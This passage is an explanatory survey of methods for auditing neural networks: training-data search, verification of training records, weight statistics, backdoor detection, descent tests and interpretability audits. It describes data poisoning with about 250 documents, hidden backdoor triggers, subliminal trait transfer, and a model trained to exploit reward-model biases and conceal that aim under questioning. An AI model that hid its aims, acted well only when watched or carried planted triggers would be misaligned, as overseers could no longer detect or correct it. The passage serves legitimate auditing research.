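A file size and a training record can give a guarantee, but a plain test gives a tighter one. Ten thousand held-out examples give a margin of √(3/20,000), or about 0.012. The factor 2ᶜ disappears because the network was already fixed when the examples were drawn. Both margins are far too wide for assessing rare failures.

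The calculation also assumed independent examples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts whole documents as examples, which makes n far smaller. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained in a special way that made it easy to compress, the paper guarantees a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

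Later bounds use martingales, which allow each token to depend on the earlier ones. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies. It finds that the guaranteed gap shrinks as models and data grow in proportion, partly because larger models lose less when compressed to a given number of bits per weight.

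This makes the guarantee narrower. It concerns how well the model would predict the next token if someone resampled it after each passage in the training data. That is different from predicting text in new documents, and even more different from conversing with a user.

### Searching the training data

Someone with the training data can check directly whether a given text is in it. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built search and counting tools to do this. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public collection for training language models, were duplicates, and that several collections contained questions from well-known tests. A model trained on those questions may get a high score by remembering the answers, and someone who sees only its outputs might never be able to tell.

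Failing to find test questions in the training data is weaker evidence than finding them, because a search can miss reworded copies. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. The model matched GPT-4's scores on those tests, and ordinary phrase matching didn't detect the reworded questions.

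Deliberately poisoned data can be harder to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. An auditor who knows the trigger phrase could quickly find those documents by searching for it, but one who doesn't would have to notice about 250 unusual documents among many millions.

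Sometimes a reader would find nothing odd in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists, then trained another copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, against 12% before. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models. Nobody could have guessed the result from reading the numbers, so even a complete and accurate record of the training data doesn't settle what a model learned.

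### Checking that a record is genuine

A developer could also hand over a false record, for instance by leaving out an embarrassing dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a third party might catch this. The developer supplies the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, and commits beforehand to the random seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose these afterwards to make a false record fit.

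The verifier can then rerun the training between two checkpoints and see whether it ends at the second checkpoint's weights. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier picks stretches at random. If the verifier reruns 10 of 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 300 of the 1,000, the chance of catching at least one falsified stretch is about 97%. If the developer falsified only one stretch, the chance of catching it is 1%, and a single stretch could easily contain 250 poisoned documents.

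Another check takes less compute. A model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them, so if the developer used the data it claims for a given stretch of training, the next checkpoint should predict those examples better than nearby ones in the record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested this on models of about GPT-2's size, and their checks together caught every attack then known from earlier work on proofs of training. This check does run the model, but only on data already in the record.

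Rerunning training is awkward because different chips round numbers differently, and the small differences grow as training goes on. If the verifier tolerates them, a dishonest developer can hide changes within the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences by computing at higher precision than needed, rounding the results and recording the rounding decisions that a rerun might get wrong. This gave exactly the same weights on three types of graphics processor, for networks of up to 117 million weights.

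Cryptography can let a verifier check how a network was trained without seeing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that a network was trained on a committed dataset by the stated procedure. A verifier can check the proof in 130 milliseconds, however long the training was. Producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

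## Can a network's quality be predicted from statistics of its weights?

Developers often publish a model's weights without the training data or any record of the training. Someone who downloads the weights can still calculate statistics from them, such as the average weight in each layer. If these statistics tend to differ between good and bad networks, they might give some idea of how well the model works.

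### Accuracy from 56 numbers

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four picture collections. All had the same four layers and 4,970 weights, but the training settings varied at random. The researchers summarised each network with 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each layer's weights, and the same seven statistics for each layer's added constants. They fitted decision trees to these numbers and the measured accuracies of 15,000 networks, then used the trees to predict the accuracy of the rest.

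The predictions had an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the images. An R² of 0.984 means the average squared error was 1.6% of the error from always guessing the average accuracy. Predictions from the training settings alone reached only 0.918 to 0.935, so the weights added useful information. The method evaluated networks without running them, but it relied on ordinary tests of 15,000 similar networks.

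Part of the task was easy, however, because many of the networks had failed to learn and did no better than guessing. Among the networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with two popular algorithms, the largest constant in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. Even the best network on these pictures got only 56% right.

The predictions were also weaker for unfamiliar networks. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. τ was 0.85 to 0.93 for networks trained on the same pictures as the networks used for fitting, and 0.60 to 0.80 for networks trained on other pictures. For 216 much larger networks, ResNets of three widths, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, meaning the trees put 64% to 80% of pairs in the right order. Ranking the ResNets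 by their accuracy on their own training data worked better, with a τ of 0.64 to 0.83.

### Reading the tail of the eigenvalues

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed an approach that doesn't need thousands of networks with known accuracy. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied it to hundreds of published models. It starts from a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, and forms the correlation matrix

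X = WᵀW / N

Each entry of X measures how similar two columns of W are. The next step is to calculate the eigenvalues of X. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the eigenvalues are the squares of these stretching factors, divided by N. If W is a large matrix of ordinary random numbers, the eigenvalues fill a limited range. Training usually makes a few of them much larger, giving their histogram a long right tail.

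The last step is to fit a power law to the tail:

number of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times as rare if α is 2, and 10,000 times as rare if α is 4. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as a sign that the layer has learned correlations on many scales.

A free program called WeightWatcher does these calculations. Its users commonly treat an α between 2 and 6 as good, a higher α as a sign of too little training, and a lower α as a sign of overfitting. These limits aren't firm, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts the upper limit at 4. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using WeightWatcher to monitor α across checkpoints of a language model, to help decide on training adjustments and choose between versions.

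To rank whole models, Martin and colleagues multiplied each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged over the layers. This "weighted alpha" ranked five ResNets correctly by accuracy, and did the same for four DenseNets. On a series of 19 ResNets, τ was 0.89 (ignoring its sign, since a lower weighted alpha is meant to indicate a better model), compared with 0.79 for the largest eigenvalue without α. But the five ResNets differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are more accurate, so counting their layers would also have ranked them perfectly.

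OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small make a better test, because they have the same number of layers and much the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT on poorer data. A lower weighted alpha should indicate a better model, yet it was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small. The largest eigenvalue was unusually small in many of GPT's layers, which lowered its weighted alpha. Plain α, which ignores the overall scale of the weights, was a better indicator of quality, since it was far above 6 in many of GPT's layers.

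Martin and colleagues therefore prefer weighted alpha for ranking well-trained models within a series, and plain alpha for spotting badly trained ones. An evaluator who doesn't yet know whether a model is well trained may not know which to use. Martin and colleagues also advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

### Separating the measure from the settings

A statistic can appear to predict quality merely because both depend on the same training setting. To check for this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 measures. In the main experiment, they chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, and tried all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training every network at the same loss and tested which measures predicted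 the gap between training and test accuracy.

They calculated τ over all the networks, and also over small groups in which only one setting varied. A positive τ means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have a larger gap, as theory predicts.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, with random guesses between equally deep networks | 0.362 | 0.11 |
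| Bound based on the layers' largest stretching factors | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness (best version) | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The measure in the first row tracks only depth but still gets 0.362 overall, which shows how easily a measure can look good. The bound in the second row, which comes from generalisation theory, ranked the networks backwards. Sharpness did best, but calculating it requires running the network, because it measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the error on the training data.

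*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter standard, judging each measure by the conditions in which it did worst, and found that none did better than chance. Jiang and colleagues' list did not include α, so their results are more relevant to the size of the weights than to heavy tails.

### Same function, different weights

The size of the weights can't settle what a network does, because it can change while the function stays the same. Take the small network from the start, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Multiply both weights into the upper hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight on its outgoing arrow by 10. The network becomes

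y = 0.1 · ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Since ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), the output is the same for every input. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 6 to 203.01, and a factor of 1,000 would take it past two million. The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the squared weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products, so the 10 and the 0.1 cancel.

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) rescale whole layers in the same way to show that most of the WeightWatcher metrics can take arbitrarily different values for networks that compute the same function. They point out that α is an exception. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 makes every eigenvalue 100 times as large, which moves the tail of the eigenvalue distribution without changing its shape, and α depends only on the shape.

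However, α is guaranteed to stay the same only when every unit in the layer gets the same factor. In the small network, the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the first layer are 2 and 2 before the change to the upper unit, and 200 and 2 after it. In a layer with thousands of ReLU units, someone could use a different factor for each unit and make the tail much heavier without affecting the outputs. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to do this, so α could still be informative about a model whose developer can be trusted not to adjust it.

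Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the norms, quartiles or eigenvalues, but it may change the output of a predictor that takes the raw list of weights as input. Unterthiner and colleagues suggested avoiding this by using sums, as in Deep Sets. In the small network, each hidden unit would be an item described by its two incoming weights and its outgoing weight, which are (1, 1, 1) for the upper unit and (1, −1, 1) for the lower. The sum is the same whichever unit comes first.

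In a deeper network, reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next. Newer predictors handle this by treating the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as labels on the arrows between them. Each unit repeatedly adds up information from its neighbours, so the order of the units doesn't affect the prediction.

A designer can deal with rescaling by first putting each unit into a standard form, dividing its incoming weights by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same number. With the outgoing weight listed last, (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 0.1) both become about (0.71, 0.71, 1.41). This makes a predictor consistent across rescaled versions of a network, but doesn't guarantee that it will be right about a new kind of network.

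### Replacing a layer with random numbers

Some layers can lose what they learned in training with little effect on a network's accuracy. To test α, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small classifiers of handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights. Resetting any one of three of the six layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but α then varied widely and was mostly far above 6. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random numbers lowered accuracy to chance, yet the values of α were similar to those after the resets that barely affected accuracy.

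They also put random weights into single layers of a ResNet, a vision transformer and two versions of GPT-2. The rank correlation between the new layer's α and the model's performance ranged from −0.13 to 0.01. In another experiment, they kept α within one of three ranges throughout training: 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. These networks performed about equally well, but worse than networks trained normally.

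A good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network. The results weaken the case for α less when it is used to describe a single layer. A layer full of random numbers is untrained, so its high α is correct in a sense, but it doesn't mean the whole model is bad. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that well-trained models tend to have an α between 2 and 6 partly because the usual random starting weights lead to values in that range.

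### Language models, size and family

Larger language models tend to be better than smaller ones, longer training usually helps, and models built from the same base tend to get similar scores. A weight statistic is therefore useful only if it predicts quality better than an evaluator could guess from a model's size, training length and base.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, calculated α for every main weight matrix in 499 models ranging from 19 million to 70 billion weights. To predict a model's test scores, they averaged the scores of the three models with the most similar pattern of α across their layers. On MMLU, where the models' scores ranged from 23 to 71, the average error was 1.95 points. A method that runs each model on a set of prompts had an error of 3.14 points on MMLU but was more accurate on two of the other three tests.

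This result may mostly reflect similarities between related models. The researchers split the models at random, so the reference half probably contained close relatives of many models in the other half. Using the same patterns, they identified the right base model for 126 of 128 derived models. They also reported that further training after pretraining barely changes the pattern, which makes it useful for tracing a model's origin but not for detecting what the further training did.

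Zhang and colleagues compared predicted and real rankings of models that had gained more than five points over their base model, in two families and on four tests. The agreement was statistically significant in seven of the eight cases, so the predictions seem to reflect more than a model's family. They did not compare their method with a prediction from model size.

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from statistical theory that uses only the last layer. The score compares the ordinary average of the eigenvalues with their geometric mean, and a lower score predicts higher accuracy. For eigenvalues of 2 and 2, the ratio of the two averages is 1, while for 200 and 2 it is 101/20, or about 5. The score's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for a set of image models, −0.66 for six Pythia language models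 and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The score did not work for vision transformers, or for models that randomly switch off units before the last layer during training.

With only six models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, in either direction, about one time in ten. The Pythia models also differ mainly in size, so ranking them by size would probably work at least as well. When Wilson and colleagues followed two Pythia models through training, the correlations with test error were higher, at 0.97 and 0.99. But test error falls during most of training anyway, and they set a constant in the score by looking up which checkpoint had the lowest test error.

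In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared weight statistics with model size as predictors of how much accuracy a model loses on data unlike its training data. They studied 116 models of language, images, proteins and other data. Across all the models, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the drop in accuracy. When they divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and type of training and chose a statistic for each group, the average correlation rose to 0.824. The number of weights alone gave 0.686, and it did as well as the chosen statistic or better in six of the groups.

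The statistics' advantage over size may be smaller than it looks, because Bae and colleagues chose them partly by seeing which ones fitted the results, in groups of 5 to 16 models. Two groups of five had a perfect correlation. Higher values of one statistic went with a larger loss of accuracy in language models like BERT but a smaller loss in protein models of similar design.

In a stricter test on new families of models for brain recordings, DNA and proteins, Bae and colleagues wrote down the statistic and its expected direction before testing each family. The direction was right every time, which is some evidence of a real pattern, though a random guess would be right half the time.

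## Do the weights show what a model was trained to do?

Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern of α reveals little about what further training, usually called fine-tuning, did to a model. An evaluator who also has the base model's weights can subtract them from the fine-tuned model's weights. The result, called the *weight difference*, contains only the effect of fine-tuning.

### The main directions of change

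Suppose someone fine-tunes the small network from the start. The weights into its hidden units were (1, 1) and (1, −1), and they become (1.7, 1.5) and (0.5, −1.7). The weight difference is:

| | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper unit | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Lower unit | −0.5 | −0.7 |

All four weights moved by similar amounts, so looking at them one at a time reveals little. But if x1 and x2 are both 1, the change adds 1.2 to the upper unit's sum and subtracts 1.2 from the lower unit's. If x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, it adds only 0.2 to each. Every pair of inputs is a mixture of these two patterns, so the fine-tuning mainly changed how the network responds when x1 and x2 rise or fall together.

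The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds such patterns in a matrix of any size. It returns pairs of input and output directions, called *singular vectors*, and a number for each pair that measures how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in that direction. Here the numbers are 1.2 and 0.2. Keeping only the stronger pair gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6), and each entry is within 0.1 of the true difference. This matrix has *rank* one, because a single pair of directions describes it completely.

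Fine-tuning often changes a weight matrix by a difference of nearly low rank, probably because of how training updates the weights. When a network learns from one token, plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the incoming activation times the error signal of the unit it feeds. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of activations, so the change has rank one. Examples that all train one narrow behavior tend to produce similar activations and errors, so their updates add up along a few directions. Varied data spread the change over more directions, and popular training algorithms rescale each weight's step separately, so the rank is rarely exactly low.

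LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the change to a weight matrix low-rank by training only the directions that make up the change. A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Watching for the new behaviour

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of how closely its activations line up with each direction. A later conversation is flagged if any token falls outside the recorded range. Finding the directions requires no forward pass, but recording the ranges and checking later conversations both require running the model.

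If ordinary conversations keep coming from the same source, then after n − 1 of them, the next one has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum for a given direction. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions to watch, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2,560/n, which falls below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations with a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. Between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations set off a false alarm.

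Those are good results for a method that needs no examples of the trigger. But at a billion uses a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means five million false alarms daily. If one conversation in ten million contained the trigger, there would be only 100 real cases a day. Zhong and Raghunathan's method can also respond to an alarm by removing the suspicious direction from the activations and letting the conversation continue, so false alarms do less harm than they would if the model refused to answer.

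They also tested models that developers had trained to forget certain topics. The alarm flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in another. Changing the second model's activations along the directions restored 77% of its original score on the biology questions, so the training had left much of that knowledge in place.

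### Asking the model what changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. They used rank-one LoRA to fine-tune 4,760 versions of a model. Each version kept bringing up some topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of the versions. The adapter was meant to make any version it was added to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

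On the remaining 100 versions, without the secret code, a language model gave the answers an average score of 4.76 out of 5 for one model with 4 billion weights and 4.82 for another. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12. The method runs the model, but never on an input that contains the trigger, so it can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test would miss.

When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The researchers compare this to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Someone reading the program can see what it does after the right password is entered, but can't easily work out the password.

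The adapter also had to be trained for the particular kind of change. The one for hidden topics scored at most 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, while an adapter trained for those models scored 4.22 or more. Every test model had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure how often the adapter would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines a related kind of evidence, the activation difference. An evaluator gets it by running the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned one, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. In a single layer, the result is the weight difference applied to the incoming activations, plus any changes passed on from earlier layers. It therefore depends on the text, unlike the weight difference.

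All these methods compare a model with its base model, which an auditor may not have. In one auditing game, an exercise in which teams look for an aim planted in a model, the teams were not given the base model.

### Finding backdoors without the base model

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, tested backdoor detection on a much larger scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. In each round, the organisers trained a set of networks and planted backdoors in some of them. They gave competing teams a labelled sample, then tested the teams' detectors on networks they had withheld. The networks' tasks included classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games and spotting malware. Where possible, the organisers trained every network from scratch, so detectors could not subtract the weights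 of a shared base model.

One way to find a backdoor from weights alone is to examine a classifier's last layer. Suppose a small sticker makes the network label any picture "dog". The last layer then has to map a far wider range of activations to "dog" than to any other label. If those activations can't be negative, as after a ReLU, training tends to produce unusually large positive weights for "dog". An auditor can add up the weights for each label and check whether one total is much larger than the others.

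Other teams trained classifiers to separate clean networks from poisoned ones. Some used statistics of each layer as input, much as Unterthiner and colleagues did to predict accuracy, and others used the weights themselves.

The main rival approach was to search for the trigger, typically with gradient-based attacks on ordinary inputs. If the same small patch pushes many pictures towards one answer, it may be the trigger. The search takes many forward passes, but it produces a candidate trigger that people can inspect and test, whereas weight analysis gives only a suspicion score.

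The programme's main measure was the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned network a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in five rounds:

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
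| Finding objects in pictures, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Spotting Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Picking the best of several detectors inflates the results in both columns. Still, weight analysis was competitive on most of these tasks, and it could be very fast. One team's program checked all the networks in a malware round in about ten minutes.

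Reese and colleagues say trigger search was arguably the more successful approach over the whole programme, especially as the networks grew. They suggest that a large network has more room for a backdoor, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis got worse as the networks got bigger. But a bigger network also has more statistics to analyse, so the classifier is more likely to pick up chance patterns when there are few labelled examples.

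### Unfamiliar models

The organisers took detectors of all kinds from three rounds of image classification and ran each one on the networks from the other two rounds. Many detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, although one team's detectors became more general over time.

Weight analysis is harder for networks trained from scratch, because their hidden units come in an arbitrary order. On digit classifiers from another competition, a classifier that used the raw weights scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the weights in each layer by size raised this to 0.87. But for one group of networks in TrojAI's 2022 image round, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. The organisers typically made such networks by fine-tuning a public model, so the units were probably still in the same order across networks, and sorting discarded that information.

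An unfamiliar trigger may be less of a problem. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, sorted weights gave scores of up to 0.99 even when the test networks had different triggers from the labelled ones.

Backdoors that work only some of the time typically lowered the detectors' scores by less than 0.05 on question-answering networks, but the effect was sometimes much larger on language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on the original language models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. In the programme's October 2024 round on instruction-following language models, all the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

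### Testing whether one model descends from another

Weights are much stronger evidence of where a model came from than of what it was trained to do. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained from the same random starting weights.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable, and ordinary training treats every position alike, so unit 17 in one model has no special reason to resemble unit 17 in a model that was initialized independently. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, the two units will probably still be similar.

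The test takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other, so that the incoming weights of paired units are as similar as possible overall. It then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order of the units. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so in a layer of ten units, the chance that every unit is paired with the unit in the same position is 1 in 3,628,800.

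This is a proper *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. Real layers have far more than ten units. The test combines the p-values from all the layers and requires no forward pass.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the relatives of Llama 2 that they list, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, while for the unrelated models they ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. One of the relatives, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

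Comparing outputs did not work nearly as well. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned Llama 2, but its outputs are less similar to Llama 2's than the outputs of Amber, an unrelated model, are.

The p-value is valid as long as at least one of the two models had ordinary training. So a developer who trusts their own training can test a stranger's model with little risk of a false match. However, the stranger can easily hide a real match by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its behaviour.

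Zhu and colleagues have another test for this case. In many transformers, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which have to move together if the units are shuffled. The test matches the two models' units using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It requires running both models and gives no exact p-value, although its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were distributed much as p-values should be. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

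These tests show only whether one model descends from another. Two models trained on the same data from different random starts count as unrelated, and a model trained to imitate another's outputs also counts as unrelated to it. When two models match, an auditor can check one for the other's known faults, but fine-tuning may have removed those faults or added new ones.

### Planted faults and ordinary ones

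The experiments on hidden behaviour mostly used faults that researchers had planted. This is a serious weakness, because a planted fault usually comes from brief training on one narrow thing, and researchers can make thousands of labelled examples to train a detector on. A fault that arises by accident in large-scale training may be mixed up with everything else the model learned, and nobody has labelled examples of it.

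Reese and colleagues support part of this objection. They say that detection is significantly easier when all the networks are fine-tuned from one known model, because a detector can directly examine what changed. TrojAI's language models were all made by fine-tuning, and the detectors still failed in the October 2024 round. Networks can also pick up weaknesses from their data without anyone planting them, such as learning to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and say that in language models they are generally harder to detect than planted ones.

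The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who applied their method to three ordinary models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise those that aligned most strongly with each direction. Emoji came up in 26 of the summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in half of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method therefore found a real habit that nobody had planted for the experiment, but it did not show that OLMo uses emoji about four times as often as Llama.

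OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check what the method had missed. Requests for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but three directions were about them. No direction was about political content, though it made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. That could be right, but an auditor without the training data could not tell this apart from a miss.

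The summaries also depend on the conversations supplied. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method won't find a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

The objection is weaker against the tests of descent, because Zhu and colleagues tried them on models that companies and universities had trained for their own purposes. It is strongest for faults that arise in the original training, because there is no earlier model to subtract, only random numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking directions from a model's weights without subtracting anything, and the alarm caught every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

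## Do audits that look inside a model find what tests miss?

A model that behaves well only when somebody is watching could pass every behavioural test. Its weights are hard to interpret without a base model to compare them with, but auditors can also run the model and read its activations to look for problems that its outputs don't show.

### Tools for reading activations

A *probe* turns a model's activations into a score by taking a weighted sum. Suppose two hidden units have average activations of (1, 3) when a model makes honest statements, and (3, 2) when its instructions tell it to lie. Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives (2, −1), so the probe doubles the first activation and subtracts the second. The honest average scores −1 and the dishonest one scores 4. A new answer with activations (3, 1) scores 5, which suggests the model is lying. Real probes use thousands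 of units. In *steering*, researchers add a direction like (2, −1) to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and see how the outputs change.

To build a probe, an auditor has to know what to look for and have examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs neither. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations a as a sum:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training favours sums that use few features and still come close to a, so almost all the f's are 0 on any given input. Researchers then label each feature, often with a language model, by looking at the texts that activate it most. A label can be wrong, and some features respond to several unrelated things.

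Newer tools describe activations in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Anthropic uses a similar tool called an activation verbalizer. The descriptions are easy to read, but the neural network that writes them can make mistakes.

All these tools run the model, so they let an auditor test it without trusting its outputs, but not without running it.

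### Four teams and a hidden aim

The best-known trial of such tools is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate the model. The aim was to get high scores from *reward models*, the networks that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting their supposed biases.

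*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. Further training then taught it to exploit most of these biases. The researchers held back five to check whether it had learned a general aim or only a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim under questioning. Hiding the aim was consistent with pursuing it, because one of the supposed biases was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in the training.

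*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. It's hard to say how much of this success came from looking inside the model. The game's interpretability audit used an SAE whose training had included the synthetic documents, which gave it an advantage. The model's outputs also revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples when researchers had it continue a passage about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant. At that rate, the chance that none of 40 samples would reveal anything about them is less than 1%.

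A human team can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the aim in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, the agent suspected from the tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so they might do worse on other models.

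Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, and the output-based tricks almost never worked on their version. But one SAE feature, among the 20 most active, responded wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding needless decimal places or telling people to vote. The SAE was not trained on the synthetic documents. However, the researchers already knew the biases and used prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so someone who didn't know the biases might have ignored it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

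### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

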